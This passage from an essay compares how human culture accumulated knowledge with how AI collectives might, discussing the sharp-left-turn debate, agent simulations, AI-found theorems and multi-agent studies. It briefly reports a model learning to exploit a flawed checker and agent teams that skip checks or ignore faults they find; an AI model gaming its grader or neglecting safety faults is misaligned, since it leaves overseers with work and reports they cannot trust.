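Language is another barrier, since scientists publish most of their international work in English. In a 2023 study, Tatsuya Amano and colleagues surveyed 908 environmental scientists and found that early-career researchers from countries with low English proficiency took almost twice as long as native speakers to read an English article. AI translation has lowered this barrier, which directly strengthens the human network.

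Many journals still charge readers, and someone without a university library may have to pay tens of dollars for one article. Secrecy is a more serious barrier because people can't pay to get past it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way for two people to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Nobody outside a few government offices could use it until 1977, when three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reinvented essentially the same method. Their version, called RSA after their initials, became the basis of security on the internet, but GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997.

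Some knowledge does not spread even when its owners publish it. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found none that had succeeded using published articles alone. The laboratories that got one working all had contact with people who had already built one. Through that contact they learned details, such as how long certain wires could be, that the articles left out because nobody knew they mattered.

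Some of these obstacles slow AI less than others. A model can read far faster than a person and can work in most major languages, so it is much better placed to make discoveries like the fish oil one. If its developer buys a licence, paywalls affect it less than they affect a private reader. But a developer cannot train a model on a discovery that a government or a competitor has hidden, and a model that has read every article about a laser may still not know about the wires. People have an advantage there because they can visit the laboratory and ask.

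These limits have uneven effects, which is one reason a count of minds is a poor guide to the gap, so the table below also compares the groups in other ways. Its least certain entries are those for the Neanderthals, whose numbers researchers can only estimate, and for AI collectives, since there is no public count of running copies.

| | Neanderthals | Upper Paleolithic *Homo sapiens* | People today | AI collectives |
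|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of minds | Unknown; probably thousands or tens of thousands at a time | Unknown overall; about 1,500 in western and central Europe in the Aurignacian | About 8.3 billion | Unknown; many copies, but few distinct models |
| Reach of contact | Mostly nearby groups; wider contact in Belgium; full extent unknown | Mostly nearby groups at first; objects later travelled 600 to 900 km | Worldwide for the 6 billion people online | Worldwide within seconds if a developer links the copies; otherwise none |
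| Medium | Demonstration and objects; probably speech, of unknown complexity | Speech, demonstration, ornaments and art | Speech, demonstration, writing, recordings and software | Text, shared files and, after retraining, weights |
| Durability of records | Memory and objects | Memory, objects and images | Centuries for some books; unwritten skill can die with its owner | As long as someone stores the files; unsaved findings vanish when a job ends |
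| Access to the rival's knowledge | Unknown; may have copied some ornaments | Unknown; interbreeding shows contact but not learning | Can question models and read published results, but not private notes or the knowledge in weights | Most public text, but not secrets or much unwritten skill |

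## Whether AI can repeat the jump that culture gave humans

Neanderthals and the *Homo sapiens* who replaced them both had culture. Whatever separated them was small compared with an older jump, from animals that learn mostly for themselves to people who inherit what others have learned. Some people who expect AI to far surpass humans have this larger jump in mind. Nate Soares argues that AI may take a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly grow in many areas at once and the methods that controlled it stop working. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* explains that Soares treats human evolution as the one known case of a general intelligence arising from scratch.

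Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that AI will not repeat the jump that culture gave humans, because that jump had a cause that AI training lacks. If AI did repeat it, the size of the human baseline would hardly matter.

### What death used to erase

When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost, because its genes carry almost none of it to its young. A whole generation's experience only slightly changes which genes are common. Brains therefore learned an enormous amount that never accumulated. Once people could pass on even a little of what they learned, knowledge built up, and progress became far faster than genetic evolution had ever been. In Pope's account, this did not require a sudden improvement in human brains.

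AI developers use most of their computing power to train one big model, whose weights keep what it learns. To copy evolution, they would have to let a large number of models learn for billions of steps each, delete them all, make one small change to the design and start again. The big model also learns from text produced by human culture, so it starts with the cultural inheritance that early humans had to build up.

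Developers train each new model from scratch, which is somewhat like losing a person's learning when they die. Pope replies that there is little old learning to recover, because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest. Even reusing all of that learning perfectly would help without being transformative.

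Researchers have also tried putting one learning process inside another, as evolution did with brains. One method used 10 to 40 times more computing in the inner process than in the outer one. In later work, researchers removed almost all of the inner computing and got about the same performance. Pope takes this as a sign that an arrangement as lopsided as evolution's, with a ratio of about a billion to one, is not even a good way to build capable AI.

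### How much faster culture is than genes

Pope gets that billion from a rough calculation. If a brain makes two updates a second, and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes

$$2 \times 3{,}600 \times 24 \times 365.25 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion updates}$$

in the time that genetic evolution makes one. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning passes into lasting culture, culture still advances by about 126,000 updates a generation, which Pope rounds to 100,000 times the speed of evolution.

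Only the 20-year figure is close to a measured quantity. Pope calls two updates a second conservative, but nobody has established what would count as one update in a brain. The calculation also counts one brain update as equal to one generation of natural selection, though Pope thinks the update is probably worth more. The figure of one part in 10,000 is the least certain guess. Most of what children learn, such as how to walk, talk and cook, their parents had already learned, so it adds nothing to the stock of knowledge. The relevant share is the learning that is both new and passed on, which could be very small.

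| Share of learning that is new and lasts | Culture's speed compared with genetic evolution |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 (Pope's guess) | about 126,000 times |
| 1 in 10 million | about 126 times |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 1.3 times |

Culture comes out ahead on almost any guess, but the size of its lead could be nearly anything.

Measurements of physical objects give a far smaller lead. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared 573 rates of change in human technology, such as arrowhead length and pot thickness, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. Over one year, the technologies typically changed about 1.5 times as fast. Over 1,000 years, they changed 5.7 times as fast, with a typical tool measurement shifting by 42 percent and a typical body measurement by 6 percent. The gap is wider when counted by generation, because many of the animals breed faster than people,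 but it is still far less than 100,000-fold. Even this smaller lead is open to dispute. Inside Science reported on another team's comparison, and Perreault objected that its animals had generations of only about a year.

None of this refutes Pope, because the thickness of a pot is a poor measure of how much the potter knows. A village could invent the potter's wheel and keep making pots of the same thickness. Perreault also had to leave out cases where a technology changed so quickly that archaeologists could not tell invention from the arrival of new people. But the 100,000 figure is best read as an illustration of how much learning could have been lost when people died, not as a measured speed.

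### Why other animals did not take off

Jan Kulveit thinks Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Evolution has produced many ways to pass information between generations. Mothers' hormones affect their unborn young, beavers leave dams behind, and many animals learn by watching their parents. In parts of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which looks like a large-scale mechanism for imitation. If losing knowledge at death was all that held animals back, other species should have made a jump like the human one.

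Pope answers that these channels are already full. If the young of a species can pick up only 50 tricks from their mothers, every generation starts 50 tricks ahead of where its genes alone would put it, but the thousandth generation is no further ahead than the tenth. If each generation of another species passes on everything it received and adds one trick, the thousandth generation inherits about a thousand. The faster learning of brains keeps adding to what the group can do only in the second species.

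A later paper by Morgan and Feldman, *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), supports this distinction. It compares human culture with animal cultures and with other ways that parents affect their offspring without changing their genes. Like Mesoudi and Thornton, Morgan and Feldman concluded that other species accumulate changes too. For example, a young leafcutter ant queen starts a new colony with a mouthful of her mother's fungus, and after millions of years the colonies' fungus is genetically different from the wild kind. But according to Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan and Feldman found that such systems eventually stop developing, whereas human culture can keep developing.

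This also helps Kulveit's case, because it leaves open why the human channel kept growing. Morgan suspects that people are unusually good at holding long plans with smaller goals inside them. Even making breakfast means fetching the pots, adding ingredients in the right order and watching the heat, and each of these has its own steps. *The transition from animal to human culture* likewise focuses on explaining the shift from traditions that merely persist to ones that keep improving. Kulveit's own candidates include fire, easier cooperation and symbolic language. He compares language to a modem, which sends far more data than a voice call over the same telephone wire. If something similar happened to human brains, the jump came from a better method and not simply from more data, and AI systems might also find a better method quite suddenly.

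The archaeological record suggests that any such change took a long time. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, assessed what kind of teaching people would have needed to pass on 103 Paleolithic techniques and customs. They infer that people could explain things openly, perhaps with gestures and words, by at least 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. Inferring how people taught from the objects they made is uncertain, but if the dates are roughly right, the human jump took hundreds of thousands of years, which is sudden only by the standards of evolution.

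### Whether the human case is evidence at all

Pope draws the very strong conclusion that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop if people understand what caused the human jump and AI development lacks that cause. He imagines a company called EVO-Inc whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run it fit landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from those explosions.

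Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objected that if this company had come to dominate the market with the world's best cars, its success would be useful evidence about carmakers. His more serious point was that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, people would surely treat that as evidence for gradual progress in AI, so its rapid development must be some evidence against it.

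Pope answered in terms of probability. Let G be the claim that learning systems in general tend to make sudden jumps. Seeing the human jump should multiply a person's odds on G by

$$\frac{P(\text{human jump} \mid G)}{P(\text{human jump} \mid \text{not } G)}$$

Soares's argument works only if the bottom number in the ratio, the probability of a jump without a general tendency, is close to zero. Pope thinks it is close to one, because the end of the waste would have caused a jump anyway. If Pope is right, the ratio is about one, and the human case doesn't change the odds of a general tendency.

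This is correct if Pope's history is correct, which Kulveit doubts. Someone who gives Pope an even chance of being right about the cause, and thinks a jump would otherwise have been very unlikely without G, should set the bottom number at about a half. This doubles the odds on G, so a person who had given G a 10 percent chance would raise it to about 18 percent. The jump then counts for more than Pope allows, but G is still unlikely.

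### The culture overhang

One reader of Pope's essay noticed that humans seem to have made at least two jumps. Culture may explain how early humans pulled away from other animals, but farming societies later pulled away from other human groups that also had culture. This complicates Pope's argument, because he says AI already has culture.

In the discussion under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, another reader suggested how AI might make such a later jump. The reader agreed that culture caused the human jump, but suggested that AI faces a "culture overhang", a huge stock of recorded knowledge that it has read without fully understanding. An AI that passed some threshold of understanding might be able to tell good sources from bad ones and build one insight on another without accumulating errors. Everything it had read would then become more useful at once. The reader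 imagined giving copies of their 12-year-old self 1,000 years to read the whole internet, and doubted that they would produce anything valuable. Copies of their 19-year-old self would probably fail too, but might just succeed spectacularly.

Unlike the waste that Pope describes, the overhang can still be recovered, because the written record exists. Before culture, what animals learned was lost when they died. Nobody knows how many connections like the one between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome remain to be found in the record.

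A third reader doubted that the threshold would be sharp. People of moderate intelligence already understand scientific reasoning and use it well when bias does not get in the way, so grasping it is unlikely to produce superhuman ability by itself. And if developers use each model to sort the training text for the next, the benefit of better judgment will come gradually, with each model. Reading also has limits, since Swanson's idea about fish oil still needed a clinical trial. An overhang should therefore matter most in fields like mathematics, where a good idea needs no experiment. AI's recent proofs of long-open theorems fit that expectation but don't confirm it, because AI can also practise and check its own work most easily in mathematics.

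### Whether AI needs culture of its own

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether AI would need to repeat the human path. He was responding to an essay based on the simulation behind *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, in which the resources needed to grow and feed a brain rise steeply with its size. In Shah's reading, humans had to learn from one another because no single brain could grow large enough to discover everything or live long enough to use it. An AI model need not die, and Shah expects its cost to rise only in proportion to its size.

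Whether sharing knowledge saves resources depends on how quickly a brain's resource use grows with its size. In a simple example, a group needs 100 pieces of knowledge, and each takes one unit of brain to discover. If resource use is the square of brain size, one brain that discovers everything uses 100², or 10,000. A hundred brains that each discover one piece and use two more units to learn from the others have a size of three and use nine each, for a total of 900. If resource use is proportional to size, the single brain uses 100 and the hundred sharing brains use 300, so sharing wastes resources.

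Shah did expect AI to learn from people in practice, because that lets it use what they already know. The argument is about what happens after that, and it doesn't account for time. One model takes a hundred times as long to make 100 discoveries in a row as 100 copies take to make one each, and the copies then have to share their results. Developers now run many copies partly for this reason. What each copy learns on a job usually disappears with its working memory, so each has something like a short life. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the capacity of that memory to a 300-page book.

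This lost learning fits Pope's idea of a wasted resource better than anything in training does, because it resembles what animals lost when they died. According to AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Malde estimated, without giving a source, that deployed models process hundreds of trillions of tokens a day. Malde argued that these tokens contain valuable lessons that developers aren't using.

By Pope's method, a year of use at 200 trillion tokens a day would amount to 3,650 times the training text of a model that had read 20 trillion tokens. If one part in 10,000 was worth keeping, the year would add a little over a third of the original training text. That would be valuable, especially since a model may learn more from a record of solving problems than from ordinary web pages, but the waste is far less than billionfold.

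AI might keep a larger share of what it learns than people do. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical model that does ten tasks a day, each using about 500,000 tokens of working memory and leaving 1,000 tokens of notes. By this crude measure, the model would keep one part in 500, which is 20 times the share Pope assumed for humans. But its notes would reach their size limit after 50 days, becoming one of Pope's full channels, and the essay predicts that real gains in intelligence will come only with the next model.

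### What Pope leaves open

Pope describes two ways AI could still progress very fast, neither of which depends on the human precedent. AI systems could do AI research, and progress could accelerate sharply around the time they start contributing more than people do. They could also collect their own training data. To get better at bioengineering, for instance, an AI might run experiments and learn from the results much faster than human scientists can. Pope expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, and he thinks developers could test their safety methods along the way.

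Mowshowitz sees less difference between AI development and human history than Pope does. He compares AI research to working out how to teach people better, and collecting training data to writing books for the next generation. Pope credits these human activities with the jump. Mowshowitz asks why progress would not become many times faster if many copies of an AI could do a researcher's job at machine speed.

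Experiments take time, which limits how much AI gains by thinking faster. A commenter on Pope's essay compared a person who takes a week to plan an experiment with a 50 percent chance of success to an AI that takes an hour to plan one with a 75 percent chance. If each experiment runs for three weeks, the person averages half a success every 28 days and the AI averages three quarters of one every 21 days, so the AI is only twice as productive despite thinking vastly faster. It could do much better by running many experiments at once, but someone would have to pay for the chips.

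The researcher Steven Byrnes suggested a further route to fast progress, which is learning without new data. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. The language models of 2023 could not improve their weights like this. Pope replied that they could, in any field where judging an answer is easier than producing one:

1. The model produces many answers.
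2. A checker picks out the best. It can be a person, a program or another model.
3. The developer trains the model on those answers, and the improved model starts again.

In chess the checker is perfect, because the rules determine who won. A computer can also check a mathematical proof. But no quick test can show which military strategy or scientific theory is better. A model that trains against a poor checker eventually learns to exploit the checker's flaws, as Cursor's programming model did.

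AI progress since 2023 has matched Pope's prediction that abilities would depend on new data for each task, a pattern that fits poorly with a single jump in everything at once. AI has made spectacular progress in mathematics and programming, where checking is comparatively easy, but physical work has proved much harder. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* points out that people can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, while developers of robot software have to visit a thousand homes to teach it to pick up dishes and fold laundry. The same essay, however, treats a humanlike learner as the main thing missing from current systems. If someone builds one, today's slow progress in robotics will be a poor predictor of later progress.

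Pope's critics have found more support in the routes to a jump that he left open. AI now does a real share of AI research, and outside evaluators have measured faster progress at one leading developer. Some models also learn from their users within hours. Neither development required an untapped resource like the one culture unlocked, and neither has yet produced the sudden, general jump that Soares describes. But AI could gain a large lead over people without one. If the pace of AI discovery doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times as fast after ten years, even though no single year would have looked like a jump.

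## What AI systems have added to knowledge so far

By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, in one case for more than 160 years. AI can therefore add to knowledge, but it is less clear whether AI collectives build on their own earlier findings or mainly draw new conclusions from what people have written. A collective that only drew conclusions from human work would still need new material from people, so it would probably find it harder to surpass human civilization by a wide margin.

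### Simulated societies

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world that researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin built to study cumulative culture among language-model agents. Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Each has to find food, dies after at most 100 steps, and can use some of its energy to reproduce. An agent perceives only the squares around it and carries forward a memory of about 150 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. It can also leave notes on squares, where other agents can read, change or destroy them. Every agent ran on the same fairly small version of the model DeepSeek-R1. The model's weights never changed, so whatever the population learned could persist only in its notes and messages.

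The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. These are the averages for six of them:

| Version | Steps the population lasted | Notes per agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard: scarce food, little guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents cannot read any notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Agents know only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents remember the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
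| Plentiful food and 20 steps of memory | 419 | 3.7 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 |

A Claude model then read the logs and traced which notes drew on earlier ones. In the standard version, the longest chain of notes averaged 175 steps. When agents couldn't read the notes, the chains stayed short. One chain began with agents recording whom they had met. Later notes proposed joint projects, set out rules for sharing energy, and combined these with other agents' maps of the food. Some agents wrote orders to report to a command hub, and others answered with manifestos for freedom.

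The researchers conclude that culture accumulates only when the population lasts, the notes stay readable, and the agents face some pressure to survive without having too much to keep track of. Giving each agent a longer memory made things worse. Agents whose instructions encouraged creativity wrote many notes and neglected to look for food.

In the four steps that Mesoudi and Thornton set out, however, a new way of doing something has to work better than the old one. The table gives some reason to doubt that the notes met this requirement, because populations that could not read any notes lasted about a third longer than the standard ones. The researchers suspect that these agents had less to think about. Most of the notes scored zero for novelty, and only about 0.4 percent of those in the standard version scored in the medium or high range. The model also knew about wikis, protocols and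 manifestos from human writing. The experiment is good evidence that agents can keep and extend a shared record, but it does little to show that the record made them more capable. A stronger model might get more use from the same notes.

An even smaller experiment gave a similar result. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave three agents no memory between turns, only a shared store of text that gradually decayed unless they rewrote it. The agents divided up roles, managed the storage and invented worlds and myths that grew more complex over time, though myths are a kind of culture that doesn't have to work in practice.

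SwarmWorld, from August 2026, comes closer to testing usefulness because its agents build devices that run. According to a summary by Envisioning, agents could inherit the program that controlled a device and run it themselves, which preserves a technique better than a description does. Most reuse began with an agent observing an existing device rather than being told about one by another agent. SwarmWorld also compared these societies of agents with a demanding alternative, in which many agents work alone and the researchers keep the best result. The societies developed a wider and more resilient range of technologies, but working alone remained competitive for producing the single best device.

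Sharing fared better in a physics study, *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), in which agents looked for ways to make an exotic electronic state of matter more robust. A connected swarm outperformed isolated agents with the same instructions, tools and quota of calculations. The paper attributes this to the breadth of the search, to recombination, and to agents building on one another's findings. Muthukrishna and Henrich credit much the same things for human innovation. Physicists had defined the problem and supplied a way to score the answers, so the agents could tell when a borrowed idea had helped.

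Without such a score, large numbers may achieve very little. Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, lets only AI agents post. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares it to the forums where programmers help one another outside their jobs, and reports more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that the agents hardly adapted to those they talked with. No agent kept its influence for long, and the network had no shared memory in which agreement could build up. Henrich's formula counts only learners who can learn from one another, so millions of agents that hardly adapt to each other do not amount to a large network. Li, Li and Zhou studied only the site's first weeks and measured what agents wrote about, not how skilled they became, but their findings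 are a reason not to estimate an AI collective's power from the number of copies.

### Theorems that people had not reached

Mathematics provides much stronger evidence that AI can go beyond existing human knowledge. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the nontrivial zeros lie on a single line. Mathematicians had not proved this, but over many years they had shown that at least 41.6 percent of these zeros lie on it.

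In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this figure to 67.2 percent. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. Sumner mostly encouraged it, such as by telling it to keep going.

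Claude's key step was to combine recent papers by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with one that Bombieri published in 2000. The ideas it needed were all in the human record, but no person had reached the result. In this respect the result resembles Swanson's discovery about fish oil, except that Claude also had to prove that the combination worked.

This took far more work than the short time suggests. Claude produced 31 million tokens over two sessions, or about 23 million words at the usual three-quarters of a word per token. A mathematician who wrote 2,000 words of notes and code every working day would need 46 years to produce as much. Most of those words did not contribute to the result, and the same would be true of a mathematician's. Still, the comparison supports Grace's view that large results need large efforts. A single copy working at a person's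 pace would not have found this in a day and a half.

AI also provided some of the direction. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* describes one copy of Claude that worked for three and a half hours on an idea another copy had assigned. It found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. Anthropic published the transcript without the model's private reasoning.

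Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect one soon. In July they estimated that a proof would come in the 2040s, and just before it appeared their estimate was 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

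This time, Alpöge chose the approach, which descends from a method Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the problem. He combined two ideas in a toy case and identified the setting where they might work in full. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes reporting by Quanta Magazine that contrasts these months of expert guidance with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The reporting also quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a blog post by another number theorist, credits both Alpöge's skill with AI and access to better models and more computing power, but does not claim to know how much each contributed.

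Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« C’était une blague »* that he has admitted the code is full of junk, so its length overstates its content. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it, several independent programs had checked it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) had certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians could therefore rely on the theorem before any of them understood the whole proof.

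The events before and after the proof are the best evidence so far that one AI discovery can lead to another. Alpöge's timeline, as described by Mowshowitz, runs from an argument OpenAI announced on October 6 to the full proof on November 16. Alpöge's announcement included a footnote suggesting a simple way to prove a related theorem about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Pierre Deligne first proved that theorem in 1974, using some of the most technically demanding methods in modern mathematics. About a day after the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned the footnote into a proof whose core is less than six pages long, according to 新智元's *数学界疯狂48小时！有限域黎曼猜想也被GPT-6 Astra攻克了* (2026).

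An OpenAI result helped Alpöge and Claude, and their result then helped an OpenAI model, all in less than two months. This looks like a very fast ratchet. But the knowledge passed between competing companies through public documents, and if OpenAI had kept its October results private, Alpöge would have started without one of the steps in the timeline. A person also chose the direction at the most important point. The episode therefore supports Farrell and Evans's view, that people and AI form one culture, at least as well as it supports the idea of an AI collective learning on its own.

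Three other results appeared in the two weeks after the Riemann proof. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules for transforming the points of a space, here one with infinitely many dimensions. The question is whether every well-behaved operator maps some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude constructed one that does not, as the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

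Linear programming means finding the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient. Mathematicians had long wanted a "strongly polynomial" method, which stays efficient however many digits the prices and quantities have. Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimization, described OpenAI's solution in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The same release included a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Huiberts considers the field's other big open problem.

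A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect a network, such as a set of towns that need cables. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding one without random choices, in time that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they wrote that the method's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

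| Result | Who or what found it | Earlier human work on the problem | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude | Stepanov's method and decades of number theory | Public Lean code, with no readable proof at first |
| Invariant subspace problem | An internal Anthropic model | Counterexamples by Per Enflo and Charles Read in other kinds of space | Five-page paper with Claude as the author, plus a formal proof |
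| Strongly polynomial linear programming | An OpenAI model | Éva Tardos's method for a special class of problems, from the 1980s | Public release by OpenAI |
| Minimum spanning trees | GPT-6.2 Astra, with three researchers who checked and simplified its work | A method by Karger, Klein and Tarjan from the 1990s that is as fast but uses random choices | Paper by the three researchers |

In each case, people had already posed the question, explained why it mattered and solved a related problem. The companies published the results but kept some of the models that produced them private, so other mathematicians can use the theorems but not those models.

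### Whether AI has outdone a society

Grace argued that a machine somewhat smarter than a person would not accomplish what a society can. On these four problems, AI did what nobody in human society had managed. She had allowed for this exception in work where the result depends on the best individual. Her general argument did not imply that the exception would matter so soon or cover problems this famous.

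But society had devoted only a small part of its effort to each of these problems, including minimum spanning trees. A famous open problem usually has only a few specialists at any given time, and most of them also teach and work on other things. An AI collective that outdoes them has surpassed a small part of civilization, though it may be the part best suited to the problem. The AI also relied on what the specialists had written, so the results cannot show how well it would have done without them.

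Grace's argument about the Manhattan Project is still untested, because none of these results required anyone to build a factory, win over a hostile committee or wait for a material to arrive. An AI collective that carried out a large physical project with little human help would be evidence against it. The theorems show that AI can now outdo human civilization at thinking and checking, but her case for civilization depends much more on other kinds of work.

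### The search for enzymes

Biology is a harder test than mathematics, because a computer cannot confirm what a molecule does in a cell. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. The agents worked for almost 20,000 hours in total, about as many as one person works in ten years of full-time employment. Much as Claude had in August, they found something new in a record that people had made, in this case DNA that people had collected and sequenced.

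Soon afterwards, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there. The Copenhagen team had shared that work with Claude. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude had not trained on users' conversations and that the company's biology team could not read them.

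If Anthropic is right and the agents worked independently, the episode is less impressive than the theorems, because a human team had already made the finding. The search would have added to public knowledge but not to what humanity knew. If people steered the agents towards the right families of genes, much of the achievement belongs to those people. If the Copenhagen work reached the agents, they would have picked up the finding rather than discovered it. The public evidence does not show which of these happened. Scientists who put unpublished results into another organization's model have to rely on the developer's account of where those results go, which is a disadvantage if the developer also does science.

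As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does. The slow part of the work, making the enzymes in a laboratory and testing what, if anything, they cut, had barely begun.

### Where groups of agents do worse

Many agents can also perform worse than one. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examines why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have also observed in human bystanders. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored the problems they found or passed them on.

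A simple calculation shows how this can cancel out the advantage of numbers. Suppose an agent that knows it is solely responsible catches a dangerous fault 60 percent of the time. In a team of five, each agent assumes that the others will look, and catches the fault only 10 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of them catches it is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

so five agents are less safe than one. Letting the agents talk to each other should help, but in the study group chats and mutual criticism did not do so reliably. Naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

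Paliskara and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated four settings in which users drew on shared resources. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. A likely reason is that an agent working for one user can benefit that user by taking more while other people bear most of the loss, which an agent serving everyone has to take into account.

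Larger groups can make this worse. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) had language models write strategies for three games in which selfish play benefits the individual but harms the group, then let the strategies compete and spread. In one set of runs, groups of four scored 67 to 83 percent on a measure of welfare, while groups of 64 scored 19 to 26 percent. Cooperative strategies also made up a smaller share of the population in the larger groups. The agents learned from one another in a sense, because successful strategies spread, but what they learned made the group worse off.

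These results weaken an assumption from the debate over Grace's essay, that AI would have no trouble coordinating with itself. Copies with identical weights do not have identical interests when they have different users, and identical weights do not determine which copy should check the brakes. Human organizations have the same problems and over centuries have developed auditors, quotas and job titles to deal with them. AI teams can adopt these solutions quickly. If a company learns that every AI team needs a safety lead, it can add one to all its teams the same day, so failures like these will probably not hold AI collectives back for long.

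### Whether agents could keep a society going

A contributor to an online forum suggested asking when AI agents could form a group that accumulates knowledge, tools and expertise over time. For comparing AI collectives with civilization, this is a better question than the one forecasters often ask, which is when AI will match every human ability that society depends on. Human institutions have had centuries to adapt to people's strengths and weaknesses. Agents have different ones, so they might sustain a society while still lacking some human abilities, or fail to sustain one despite being better than people at most individual tasks.

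The contributor also asked whether a single agent might have more control over the direction of such a group than any person has over civilization. This seems quite possible, because no human scientist can redirect all of science, but a model that sets the tasks for thousands of copies could redirect all of them with one mistaken idea about what is worth studying.

Existing systems meet parts of this test. TerraLingua's agents passed on a shared record through many generations, but their notes could not change their world, and food kept appearing without any work. SwarmWorld added tools that other agents could run. Emergence AI, a company that makes AI agents, ran five 15-day simulations to test whether agent societies last. Fortune (2026) reported that the society running on Claude became a largely stable democracy without any crime, while the one running on Grok had 183 crimes and died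 out within four days. Fifteen days is too short to show whether even the stable society would have learned much.

Agents may come closest to passing in mathematics, because they can check and build on one another's proofs without a laboratory. Claude has also set tasks for its own copies. But people still choose most of the problems. In August, after 650 failed ideas, Claude was sceptical that it could make progress, and it found the new bound only because Sumner asked it to try again. A self-sustaining group of agents would need its own way to decide when to retry a failed search.

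A group of AI agents would also need to pass on what it had learned when a new model replaced the old one, which developers now arrange. Outside mathematics and programming, the group would need laboratories to test its ideas, or it would probably accumulate errors along with knowledge. The chips that the agents run on also wear out, and replacing them takes mines, power stations, some of the most complicated factories ever built, and people who know how to keep them all working.

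## How fast people take up what AI finds

When AI discovers something that everybody can read and use, human knowledge grows along with AI's, so how far people fall behind depends partly on how quickly they learn what AI finds. A town that can learn only 25 new techniques a year eventually falls behind a camp that discovers 40. But people often learn faster when there is more to learn, which can stop the gap from growing.

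### A model of catching up

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps published a model of how technology spreads from the people who develop it to everyone else. Farmers with more education tended to adopt new methods earlier, and Nelson and Phelps proposed that education helps an economy grow by helping people use existing inventions.

In their model, followers keep closing a fixed share of the distance to the frontier, the most advanced knowledge anyone has. If AI is at the frontier, let T be its stock of knowledge, A the stock that people have, g the rate at which T grows, and u the uptake rate. Then

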